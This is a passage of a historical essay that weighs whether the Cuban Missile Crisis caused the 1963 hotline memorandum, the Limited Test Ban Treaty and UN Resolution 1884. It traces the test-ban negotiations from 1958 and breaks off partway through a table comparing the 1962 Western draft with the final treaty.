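# Whether the Cuban Missile Crisis caused the 1963 arms control agreements

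## The agreements of 1963 and what it means to say the crisis caused them

In the twelve months after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union reached three agreements about nuclear weapons. They set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, known as the hotline; signed a treaty with Britain that banned all nuclear tests except those underground; and backed a United Nations resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. In November 1963, the UN General Assembly expressed its satisfaction with all three in a single paragraph. Many accounts name the crisis as their cause because the agreements followed so closely on a near-war. Other accounts point out that diplomats had been working on a test ban since 1955, and that both governments had reasons to want one that had little to do with Cuba. The dispute also bears on the present-day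 hope that a frightening accident with artificial intelligence would push governments into an international agreement.

The crisis lasted thirteen days. On 16 October President John F. Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile bases under construction in Cuba. Soviet officials had repeatedly denied any such plan, and the missiles could reach most of the continental United States, according to the *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*. Kennedy at first favoured air strikes, then chose a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" and announced on television on 22 October. On 27 October Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, secretly met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and told him that the United States would soon remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles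 from Turkey, though not as part of any public settlement. The next morning the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba; Kennedy promised not to invade. The quarantine continued until 20 November, after the Soviet Union had also agreed to withdraw its bombers, and the Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963, according to the Office of the Historian's *Cuban Missile Crisis*.

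### The three agreements

The hotline came first. American and Soviet delegates to the disarmament talks in Geneva signed the memorandum on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) describes the link as "for use in time of emergency" and requires each government to maintain it on its own territory, keep it working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The hotline was a teletype link rather than a telephone line. Its main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a reserve, according to the State Department narrative *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English, so each side supplied the other with four sets of machines for its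 own alphabet and a year's spare parts. The memorandum does not limit any weapons or oblige a leader to send a message, answer one, or wait for a reply before acting.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, requires more of its parties. Negotiators initialled it in Moscow on 25 July 1963, the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October. The text in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* has five articles. Article I forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The words "any other nuclear explosion" extend the ban to peaceful explosions. George Ball, then acting secretary of state, explained to Kennedy that without additional controls it would be difficult to tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test. The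 parties also promise not to help anyone else carry out a forbidden explosion.

The treaty allows underground tests of any size, so long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing state's borders. It provides for no inspectors or monitoring body, and does not limit how many weapons a state may build, where it may station them or when it may use them. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Amendments need a majority that includes all three original signatories, so each has a veto. When other parties tried to extend the treaty to underground tests in 1991, the United States made clear that it would block the amendment. France and China never signed, and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

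The agreement on orbital weapons, Resolution 1884 of 17 October 1963, is by far the weakest of the three. The UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the First Committee* (1963) gives the text, which welcomes the stated intention of the United States and the Soviet Union not to station weapons of mass destruction in space, and "solemnly calls upon all States" to refrain from putting them in orbit or on celestial bodies. Delegates adopted it by acclamation. Such a call creates no legal duty, and American officials wanted it that way. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records Secretary of State Dean Rusk reminding colleagues that an Assembly resolution was not binding and saying they were starting "at the bottom of the ladder" of obligations. Kennedy preferred a resolution because it would avoid trouble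 with Congress. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had wanted something closer to a formal agreement.

The resolution does not provide for inspection. Its wording does not cover ballistic missiles, which pass through space without entering orbit, or the design and manufacture of orbital weapons that stay on the ground. A later American paper, which the National Reconnaissance Office (2015) cleared for release, predicted that Moscow would defend its orbital rockets by arguing that the resolution did not prohibit designing and building them. States did not accept a binding ban on deploying such weapons until the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

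### Why a test ban mattered, and why underground tests were the hard case

Most of the argument about causes concerns the test ban treaty, which took eight years to negotiate. Governments relied on tests to improve their weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued in April 1963 that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. A ban would therefore slow the competition between the superpowers, and it might also hold back countries that had no bomb yet. Kennedy told reporters in March 1963 that he could see a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations, and *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) treats this worry as one of his central motives. Fallout, the radioactive debris from explosions in the open air, was another concern. The four nuclear powers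 carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003).

These purposes called for different treaties. A comprehensive test ban, covering underground explosions too, would have done most to restrain weapons development. A partial test ban would prevent most of the fallout but let the laboratories keep developing weapons through underground tests.

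The difficulty of detecting underground tests stood in the way of a comprehensive ban. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive particles that aircraft can collect far away, and instruments can also pick up its sound and electromagnetic signal. A well-contained underground explosion gives a distant observer little except a tremor, which could also come from an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to assess what a monitoring system could achieve. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Because the posts could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, the experts accepted that doubtful cases would require on-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to the place where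 the ground had shaken.

New data from American underground tests then led Washington to conclude that the methods of 1958 were less effective than the experts had believed, and that signals below magnitude 4.75 needed further research as well as inspections, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Burr and Montford note that this pessimism later proved mistaken, but it hardened the American position at the time. Soviet leaders saw inspectors as spies. The two sides disagreed over how many visits to allow each year, how large an area a team could search and who would serve on it. In 1962 they also discussed black boxes, sealed automatic seismic stations that might replace some of the inspectors. A partial ban avoided the dispute over inspections because each side trusted its own instruments to detect explosions in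 the air, in space and under water.

### The road from 1958 to 1963

The main dates, most of them from the State Department's history and from Kimball and Boese, are these.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March 1958 | The Soviet Union announces that it is halting its tests and asks the other powers to follow |
| July–August 1958 | The Geneva experts report on detection |
| 31 October 1958 | Test-ban talks open in Geneva. Within days all three powers stop testing, without a treaty: the moratorium |
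| 1 May 1960 | Soviet forces shoot down a U-2 over their own territory, and the chance of a deal at the Paris summit disappears |
| 1 September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing, which ends the moratorium. The United States follows two weeks later |
| September 1961 | Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, propose a ban on atmospheric tests. Moscow refuses |
| August 1962 | Washington and London offer a partial test ban. Moscow refuses again |
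| 16–28 October 1962 | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
| 19 December 1962 | Khrushchev writes to Kennedy that he will accept a few inspections a year |
| 10 June 1963 | Kennedy announces three-power talks in Moscow and promises not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests |
| 20 June 1963 | The hotline memorandum |
| 2 July 1963 | Khrushchev calls for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water |
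| 15–25 July 1963 | The three powers negotiate the treaty in Moscow |
| 5 August 1963 | The foreign ministers sign it |
| 24 September 1963 | The US Senate approves it by 80 votes to 19 |
| 10 October 1963 | The treaty enters into force |
| 17 October 1963 | The General Assembly adopts Resolution 1884 |

Nearly nine months passed between the end of the crisis and the initialling of the treaty, and historians explain that interval differently. In the catalyst account, the missile crisis was the decisive cause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes Kennedy and Khrushchev as "alarmed by how close they had come" to nuclear war. The historian Stephen Buono (2025), in *The Cosmic Bomb*, writes that the treaty "certainly flowed from Cuba", as did the hotline.

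A rival explanation is that the ban came from earlier diplomacy, since the Western powers had been offering versions of a partial ban from 1959. Another is that public fear of fallout made open-air testing politically damaging for any government that continued it. Some accounts emphasise China, because the Soviet and Chinese communist parties were breaking with each other (the Sino-Soviet split) and a test ban would isolate Beijing, which was preparing its first bomb. The last explanation concerns Germany. Moscow feared a West German bomb and distrusted the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would serve. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to accompany the ban.

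### Four things "caused" can mean

People disagree partly because "caused" can mean different things. Someone who says that the crisis caused the agreements may mean that there would have been no agreement without it. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past event had not occurred. The claim needs a time limit, because showing that a test ban would have come by 1975 anyway would not show that one could have been reached in 1963 without the crisis. The best evidence against the claim is that earlier negotiations came close to succeeding. Burr and Montford report that by the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a ban with an exception for small underground tests, leaving two questions for the heads of government to settle in Paris. The Paris summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. An agreement was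 evidently within reach that year without a missile crisis, although the leaders might still have failed to settle the remaining questions.

A more modest claim is that an agreement was coming sooner or later, and the crisis explains why it came in 1963. To support this claim, evidence from the months between October 1962 and July 1963 has to show that the crisis, rather than something else, moved the talks along.

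The claim about content is that the crisis explains the agreements' terms, such as why the ban left out underground tests. Historians can largely settle this claim by comparing the drafts from before and after October 1962.

Finally, the crisis may have made the leaders want things from each other that they had not wanted before. This is the hardest effect to establish, since public positions are a poor guide to private fears. On 6 November 1962, nine days after Khrushchev's announcement, the General Assembly voted paragraph by paragraph on a resolution about testing. The United States and Britain opposed the paragraph that asked for all tests to stop by 1 January 1963. The Soviet bloc opposed the one that recommended a partial ban together with an interim halt underground, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the vote. Both sides had kept to their old positions.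 Yet six weeks later Khrushchev offered inspections, so the vote may show only that diplomats in New York still had their old instructions. Even proof that fear changed a leader's aims would not show that it led to a treaty, because a frightened leader can also decide to build more missiles.

The resolution on orbital weapons shows that evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Canada proposed a separate ban on such weapons in the spring of 1962. On 2 October, two weeks before he saw the photographs from Cuba, Kennedy approved the idea of a ban by declaration, without inspectors. An American official took it to Gromyko and Dobrynin on 17 October, when the crisis was still secret. They replied that the United States would first have to give up its bases in Europe and Asia. In September 1963 Gromyko told the General Assembly that his government was ready to agree "here and now",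 with no such condition.

The basic idea was older than the crisis, which counts against the claim about content. The Soviet Union changed its mind afterward, which fits the claim about timing. Buono adds that a State Department paper on negotiations after Cuba had revived the proposal. But these dates cannot show that the crisis was necessary. By the summer of 1963 the Soviet Union was getting useful pictures from its own spy satellites and had dropped its objections to American ones. Independently of the crisis, that removed one of the main disputes over military uses of space.

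## The case that the crisis was the catalyst

Supporters of the catalyst account argue that the crisis changed what Kennedy and Khrushchev were prepared to risk. Both leaders saw how close they had come to a war they didn't want, and neither was willing to go through another such crisis. The settlement also gave them enough standing at home to negotiate with an enemy. On this view, proposals for a test ban or a communications link had stalled before October 1962 because the two leaders felt no great urgency about them, and the crisis created that urgency.

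In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the political scientist Graham Allison (2022) argues that fear of nuclear war led Kennedy to arms control. During the crisis, Kennedy told his brother that the risk of nuclear war was between one in three and even. Even at one in three, the chance of getting through five such confrontations without a war is about 13 percent, so having survived one was little comfort. Allison says Kennedy concluded that each superpower would have to restrain itself to get restraint from the other, and traces the hotline, the end of American testing in the atmosphere and the later arms control treaties to that lesson. Journalists give a shorter version. DW's *Ukraine war* says that "profound shock" led both sides to agree on the hotline.

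The argument that the crisis strengthened the two leaders at home works better for Kennedy than for Khrushchev. Before the crisis, Republicans led by Senator Kenneth Keating called Kennedy's Cuban policy timid, and the historian William Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes Cuba as his "domestic Achilles heel". Once Kennedy seemed to have forced the missiles out, he was harder to accuse of weakness when he proposed a treaty with Moscow. Khrushchev could point to the American promise not to invade Cuba, but some of his allies saw a retreat. According to Thomas Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, hardliners in Hanoi decided that the Soviet Union was weak and stepped up the war in South Vietnam.

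### How the account changed

Kennedy's staff wrote the first histories. His speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, published a long biography in 1965, and Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked in the White House, published *A Thousand Days* the same year. Schlesinger called Kennedy's handling of the crisis "brilliantly controlled" and "matchlessly calibrated", and suggested that the thirteen days might prove a turning point in East-West relations. Robert Kennedy drafted his memoir, *Thirteen Days*, to help his campaign for president, and Sorensen edited it for publication after his assassination. In these books, American skill produced the results, because firmness made Moscow back down and restraint showed that Washington could be trusted with power. All three men were loyal to a dead president whose main diplomatic achievement was the test ban treaty, so they had good reason to present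 the treaty as the reward for his conduct over Cuba.

Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, drew on the journal he kept in office to write *Kennedy, Khrushchev and the Test Ban* (1981). The book is about the treaty rather than the crisis, and its account begins under Eisenhower. On that timeline, the crisis can at most have revived a negotiation that was already several years old.

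American records released in the 1980s and 1990s showed a worried president where earlier accounts had described a confident one. In 1986 the psychologist James Blight read newly declassified papers at the National Security Archive, including notes of a briefing on 21 October 1962 at which the head of the Tactical Air Command admitted that air strikes would probably not destroy all the known missiles. In March 1987 Blight brought Kennedy's advisers together to discuss the documents. There they heard a letter from Dean Rusk, who revealed that Kennedy had prepared a way out on the night of 27 October. If the private approach to Moscow failed, an intermediary would ask the UN secretary-general to propose trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, and Kennedy could then accept. On the White House tapes, which the Kennedy Library released in 1996, Kennedy doubts that the United States could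 justify an invasion after turning down such a trade. This evidence made fear a more convincing motive for the diplomacy of 1963 and weakened the claim that Kennedy had simply taught Moscow a lesson.

The records also complicated the argument about Kennedy's standing. At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, the former ambassador Dobrynin challenged Sorensen about the Jupiter missiles, and Sorensen admitted that he had cut a "very explicit" reference to the deal from Robert Kennedy's manuscript. Blanton describes a meeting on 30 October 1962 at which Robert Kennedy returned a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned the trade, and said that its publication could do "irreparable harm" to his political career. The public gave the president credit for a settlement without knowing its full terms. That credit may still have helped him in 1963, but he would probably have received less if the trade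 had become public.

Until the Soviet archives began to open, historians had little evidence for the claim as it applies to Khrushchev. They had his public statements and his memoirs, published in the West in the 1970s, which Morgan calls self-serving. Notes that his aide Vladimir Malin took at meetings of the Soviet leadership became available in the 1990s. They show Khrushchev pulling back almost immediately after Kennedy's speech of 22 October, turning round ships still on their way to Cuba and forbidding his commanders there to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. Blanton concludes that both leaders stepped back because they felt events "spinning out of control".

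Other discoveries of those years bear less on the treaty than they first appear to, because only the danger that leaders perceived in 1962 and 1963 could have influenced their decisions. In Havana in 1992, the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov astonished the American veterans by mentioning that Soviet forces in Cuba had held tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invading army. Ten years later, researchers established that each of the four Soviet submarines near the blockade line had carried a nuclear torpedo. The crisis was therefore more dangerous than Kennedy had thought, but he did not know about the torpedoes, so they cannot have been a reason he sought a test ban in 1963.

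In the 2020s historians have mostly described the crisis as a near-catastrophe that ended, by luck, in a draw. Morgan's examples are Martin Sherwin's *Gambling with Armageddon* and Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*. Some recent writers also treat the crisis as only one cause among several. *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, argues that the crisis made the test ban "possible, even necessary", but lists it beside worldwide opposition to atmospheric testing and the wish to stop more countries getting the bomb. Sixty years of research have strengthened the evidence that both leaders were frightened, but have not shown that fear was enough to produce a treaty.

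### What the leaders wrote on 27 and 28 October

The best direct evidence comes from letters that Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged while the missiles were still in Cuba. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its own from Turkey. He wrote that such an agreement could "make it easier to reach agreement on banning nuclear weapons tests". He wanted the two matters settled in parallel but not linked, "because these are different issues". He added that the two governments' positions on testing were already "very close together".

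Kennedy replied the same day, saying that a settlement over Cuba would ease tensions and allow work on a more general arrangement about other armaments. He was also willing to discuss a détente between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but work on the missile sites had to stop first.

The next morning Khrushchev announced the withdrawal. In the same message, the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, he said he would like to "continue the exchange of views" on prohibiting nuclear weapons and on general disarmament. Kennedy replied that afternoon (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). He wrote that events had been nearing a point where they "could have become unmanageable", and that perhaps now, "as we step back from danger", the two governments could make real progress on disarmament. He gave priority to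 the spread of nuclear weapons, "on earth and in outer space", and to a test ban.

In their letters of 28 October, Khrushchev and Kennedy also discussed an incident that showed both men how a war might start by accident. Khrushchev complained that an American reconnaissance plane had entered Soviet airspace over Chukotka, opposite Alaska, when everything was at combat readiness. Soviet forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied that the plane was unarmed and had been collecting air samples from Soviet nuclear tests, and that its pilot had made a navigational error on the way back from the North Pole. According to Blanton, the American fighters that took off during the incident carried nuclear-tipped missiles. A quick way for one leader to explain a mistake to the other was a more obvious remedy than a test ban, under which each side would still have needed such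 flights to check the air for debris.

These passages show that both leaders connected the end of the crisis with arms control at the time. They are weaker evidence that the crisis changed anyone's terms. In them, neither man offered a specific number of inspections or accepted a proposal he had previously refused. Khrushchev's words "continue" and "very close together" refer to talks already under way. He had also made his letter of 27 October public, and its reference to presenting humanity with "a fine gift" suggests that he was writing for a wider audience as well as for Kennedy.

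### The hotline

The hotline is the strongest evidence that the crisis was the catalyst, because the crisis exposed the problem the hotline was meant to solve. On 26 October a messenger brought a long letter from Khrushchev to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. local time, according to the telegram heading reproduced in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). The text reached the White House at 9:15 p.m. in Washington, about eleven and a half hours later, since Moscow was seven hours ahead. Other messages moved faster, though Time reported in 1963 that some exchanges took as long as seven hours. Khrushchev's second letter, with the new demand about Turkey, arrived before Kennedy had answered the first. Steven Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) recounts how Kennedy's advisers had to guess at Moscow's intentions from two contradictory letters.

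By the end of the crisis, both governments were bypassing their own diplomats. Khrushchev had his acceptance broadcast on Radio Moscow because the usual channels were too slow, according to Simon and Simon (2020) in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*. Kennedy replied to the broadcast before he received the official text.

The idea of a direct link was several years old by then. Miller dates the first unsuccessful proposals to 1958 at the latest. In March 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev asking for a telephone line open day and night, with interpreters standing by. Thousands of readers joined his campaign, and Gorkin won public support from Kennedy, Nixon and Khrushchev. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who worked on nuclear strategy, argued for the link inside the government in 1961, while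 working for the Defense Department. He persuaded a policy planner at the State Department, who persuaded the head of the planning staff.

Other officials resisted the plan. Stephen Thacher (1990), in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, reports that some at the State Department disliked the president talking to the Soviet leader behind their backs, and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. The John Birch Society, a far-right anti-communist group, organised letters against the plan. Even after the administration adopted it, supporters struggled to get the bureaucracy to treat it as a priority.

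Both governments had nevertheless proposed a communications link before the crisis, according to a historical introduction to the memorandum. On 18 April 1962 the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in its outline of a disarmament treaty. On 16 July the Soviet Union added a similar provision to its own draft, but would not separate it from the rest of its programme for general and complete disarmament, which had no prospect of early agreement. A week later a reporter asked Kennedy whether he was making progress toward a direct telephone line to Khrushchev. Kennedy (1962) said in *The President's News Conference* that he was not, and that he did not think communications were the problem: "We understand each other, but we differ."

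After the crisis, Washington took the proposal for a direct communications link with Moscow out of the larger disarmament package. On 12 December 1962 American diplomats in Geneva submitted a paper on the risk of war through "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". It listed several measures, including the link, that governments could adopt separately or together. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, accepted the link on 5 April 1963, and the two delegations opened direct talks four days later, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*. They held nineteen sessions between 6 May and 20 June, when they signed the memorandum.

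Most of the hotline negotiation concerned practical details. The negotiators chose text over speech, partly because of the language barrier. *Time* reported that Kennedy also feared a few heated words on the telephone might lead to war. The teletype machines sent 66 words a minute over about 4,800 miles of cable and microwave links, so a 1,500-word letter would take some 23 minutes, plus translation time. Each government prepared the tapes that the other needed to decode its messages and delivered them through the other's embassy in its own capital, so Soviet tapes for Washington went through the American embassy in Moscow. Moscow paid for the line as far as Helsinki, Washington paid for it as far as London, and they split the cost of the stretch between.

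The link went into service at the end of August 1963. It was well suited to a crisis like Cuba, which unfolded over days and in long letters, but less useful for the sudden emergencies its advocates also had in mind. Thacher observes that if a missile had been launched by accident, the teletype could hardly have carried more than a message prepared in advance. The link also did not guarantee that leaders would use it to calm each other. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to warn President Lyndon Johnson of a clash that could lead to "a grave catastrophe".

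The history of the hotline is good evidence that the crisis affected the timing of an agreement. The two governments had the same idea before them in July 1962 and in April 1963. In between, Washington began to offer it separately and Moscow stopped insisting on the rest of its programme. Both changes followed a crisis in which slow messages had made matters worse. But the crisis did not supply the content of the agreement. Allison writes that Kennedy proposed the hotline "immediately after the missile crisis", but his government had first proposed it six months earlier, and Khrushchev took more than five months after the crisis to accept it. The hotline was also cheap and simple, and neither side had to give up any weapons for it, so the agreement does not show that the crisis had frightened leaders enough to stop testing bombs.

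### Sequence and cause

The main weakness of the catalyst account is that it relies on the order of events, and an agreement that followed the crisis need not have resulted from it. The hotline's purpose links it to the crisis, but the test ban has no such connection, since atmospheric testing did not cause the crisis and ending the tests would not have prevented another one. Other events between October 1962 and July 1963 could explain Khrushchev's change of position just as well.

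Fear also doesn't explain why the governments agreed on some subjects and not others. In their October letters, Kennedy and Khrushchev discussed a test ban, general disarmament, and a détente between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Within a year they had agreed to a partial test ban, but not to general disarmament or a pact between the alliances. Something other than shared fear must have made the test ban easier to reach.

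Supporters of the account can reply that the leaders themselves drew the connection, and continued to do so when they had a treaty to negotiate. In April 1963, Kennedy and Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev to revive the test-ban talks, and reminded him that in October 1962 they had both promised renewed efforts on disarmament (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet*, 1963). Kennedy returned to the dangers of misunderstanding in a crisis in his speech at American University that June. When the hotline agreement was signed ten days later, Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step" and hoped that "more encompassing measures" would follow.

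Kennedy and Macmillan's letter is better evidence than a memoir because they wrote it before they had a success to explain. It shows that they thought the memory of the October crisis might move Khrushchev, but not that it did. They also did not treat the crisis as the starting point, since they opened the letter by recalling correspondence from February and March 1962 about the chances of agreeing on a treaty to ban nuclear tests.

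## The case that the treaty was drafted before the crisis

By October 1962 the Western powers had offered the Soviet Union a partial test ban three times. The third offer was a complete draft treaty, presented on 27 August 1962, seven weeks before Kennedy saw the photographs of missile sites in Cuba. The negotiators who met in Moscow the following July worked from that draft and finished in eleven days. On this reading, the 1963 treaty resulted from years of diplomacy, and the crisis came too late to shape it.

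### The negotiations from 1958 to 1961

The first plans for a test ban relied on a large international organisation. As Burr and Montford point out, the Geneva experts of 1958 had left unclear who would staff their 170 or so control posts and how the organisation would decide whether to inspect the site of a suspicious tremor. Both questions were still open when the test-ban talks began on 31 October 1958. That day the Soviet delegation presented a short draft banning all tests, but the Western delegations wanted a treaty that set out the control system in detail.

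*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on the conference records and interviews with many of the American participants, says the proposed system would have been far larger than any existing international organisation. Moscow at first wanted local staff at each post, with one or two foreign controllers, while Washington and London wanted no local staff. By December 1959 the two sides had agreed that a third of each post's staff would be Soviet, a third British and American, and a third from other countries, but they then argued about which other countries to include.

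In a letter to Khrushchev on 13 April 1959, Eisenhower proposed reaching a comprehensive test ban in stages, starting with the tests that were easiest to detect. The first stage would ban tests in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 kilometres, with some international controls. The Soviet government continued to insist on a comprehensive ban.

In February 1960 the United States proposed a broader first stage. It would have banned tests in the air and under water, tests in space up to whatever height the parties could monitor, and underground explosions that produced a tremor of magnitude 4.75 or more. Smaller underground tests would have stayed legal while scientists looked for better ways to detect them. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, immediately asked whether the three powers would suspend those smaller tests in the meantime, and the American delegate said no. On 19 March the Soviet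 Union accepted the threshold, on condition that all three governments also promised not to test below it during the research. Tsarapkin suggested four or five years, and added that the promise should not lapse automatically if the research failed.

That exchange produced the near-agreement of spring 1960. Burr and Montford list two questions left for the Paris summit, the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. Jacobson and Stein's account suggests that the negotiators were further apart. They had also failed to agree on the balance of East and West in the seven-member control commission, whether a single power could block its budget, and how independent its chief administrator should be. These disputes were still unresolved at the end of 1960, months after the U-2 incident wrecked the summit.

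In September 1961 the West stopped insisting on international controls, at least for atmospheric tests. Two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests that produced fallout, with each country relying on its own instruments to detect violations. A small group of American and British officials had written the proposal in Dean Rusk's office, chiefly to embarrass Moscow. They would have honoured an agreement, but none of them seriously expected one. Khrushchev rejected the offer on 9 September.

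The Soviet government answered with its own plan on 28 November. It proposed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, with only national instruments to verify the ban, as before, and to suspend underground tests until the powers had agreed on controls as part of general disarmament. It cited the Kennedy–Macmillan offer as evidence that inspectors were unnecessary. The West refused. Arthur Dean, by then the chief American negotiator, explained that the September offer had expired, and the two Western governments went back to demanding an international control system. Jacobson and Stein think these governments mainly wanted to stay free to test in response to the Soviet series. Within five months, each side had rejected a ban on atmospheric tests that required no inspectors. The main substantive difference between the two plans was the Soviet proposal to suspend underground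 tests.

### The two drafts of 27 August 1962

In March 1962 the discussions moved to a new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which included eight countries outside both alliances. On 25 July the Brazilian delegate suggested concentrating on tests in the atmosphere and in space, which did the most harm and were easier to monitor. By early August all eight had endorsed the idea, some more warmly than others. By then, senior officials in Washington had approved a draft partial treaty only as a fallback. They decided to present it at once because Moscow had reacted badly to the outline of their new comprehensive proposal and the eight countries had responded well to a partial ban.

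On 27 August the American and British delegates therefore offered the Soviet Union a choice of two treaties. Kennedy and Macmillan (1962), in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing*, declared a "strong preference" for the comprehensive one. They were ready to sign the other if it represented "the widest area of agreement possible at this time".

The comprehensive draft would have set up an International Scientific Commission of fifteen states, which Dean described as four from the West, four from the Soviet bloc and seven that both sides had nominated. Countries would staff the detection stations on their own soil under international supervision. An executive officer would certify which unexplained tremors were open to inspection. If one of these was in the Soviet Union, the United States or Britain could demand a visit, up to a yearly limit that the draft left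 blank. Dean offered to let the inspectors travel in Soviet aircraft with Soviet pilots, and to restrict their use of cameras and binoculars on the way.

The partial draft had a preamble and six articles, and created no organisation. Its drafters knew that national instruments could not detect everything it prohibited. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States had only "a very limited and unevaluated capability" to detect explosions in outer space. The first satellites designed for that purpose were not launched until autumn 1963. The United States also had no way to prove that a test had taken place in a Soviet lake. Officials included inland waters anyway, because they did not want to test in Lake Michigan and hoped the treaty would restrain the Soviet Union.

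The Soviet delegate, deputy foreign minister Vasily Kuznetsov, criticised both drafts the same day, as the New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals* (1962). He gave his reasons at greater length on 28 August, in a private meeting of the three nuclear powers, which he chaired. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962) records the discussion.

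Kuznetsov objected to the comprehensive draft because it made inspection compulsory. He said that the West wanted inspectors for military and political reasons unrelated to a test ban. He argued that national stations had recorded every test so far, including the underground ones, and that neither side had accused the other of cheating during the moratorium. The second claim was wrong. Jacobson and Stein note that in December 1959 *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, had accused the United States of secret underground tests. The first claim did not address the West's worry about how to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Joseph Godber, the British delegate, asked for any scientific publication showing that instruments could identify every underground explosion, but Kuznetsov produced none at the meeting. He also complained that the draft disregarded a compromise that the eight non-aligned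 countries had proposed in April and Moscow had accepted as a basis for talks.

Kuznetsov objected to the partial draft on different grounds, since it required no inspections. He said that banning tests in three environments would make them legal in the fourth, underground. Governments could then explode bombs there "without fearing condemnation" from world opinion, and the public would wrongly believe that the danger had passed. He also argued that underground testing would keep the arms race going, and quoted Dean, who had told the committee eleven days earlier that even small underground tests could produce new tactical weapons, improve the triggers of large bombs, and perhaps lead to a pure fusion weapon. Kuznetsov said the West was keeping a loophole for itself while trying to "pinion the arms of the Soviet Union", and that Moscow would then have to keep testing too.

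Godber found the point about legality "very strange", because no treaty prohibited underground tests at the time and the draft would not change their status. He compared the four environments to four unmarried mothers, and said that arranging weddings for three would not harm the fourth. Kuznetsov replied that the analogy was out of place.

Godber made the stronger argument in that exchange, but the objection about military advantage had some merit. Jacobson and Stein judge that the United States led in weapons below one megaton, which could be tested underground, while the Soviet Union had gone further with very large ones. A partial ban would have let the Americans keep testing the weapons in which they led. Kuznetsov was also speaking during a Soviet test series, which had begun on 5 August with an explosion of about 30 megatons. An immediate ban would have cut the series short.

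The non-aligned delegates tried to reach a compromise by adding a pause in underground tests to the partial draft. Some called it "a voluntary restraint" because the West disliked the word "moratorium". Dean and Godber refused because the Soviet Union had abandoned the last unpoliced halt to testing. When the committee adjourned on 7 September, nobody expected an early agreement.

### From the draft to the treaty

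When the Moscow talks opened on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev presented a Soviet draft that strongly resembled the one from October 1958 but left out underground tests. The Western delegations replied with their draft of August 1962. They tried for a few days to reopen the question of a comprehensive ban, and then both sides agreed to work from the Western text. The table compares that text with the treaty they initialled on 25 July.

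| Subject | Western draft, 27 August 1962 | Treaty, 25 July 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Bans weapon tests in the atmosphere, above it and at sea, and any others that send radioactive debris abroad | The same environments and the same rule on debris |
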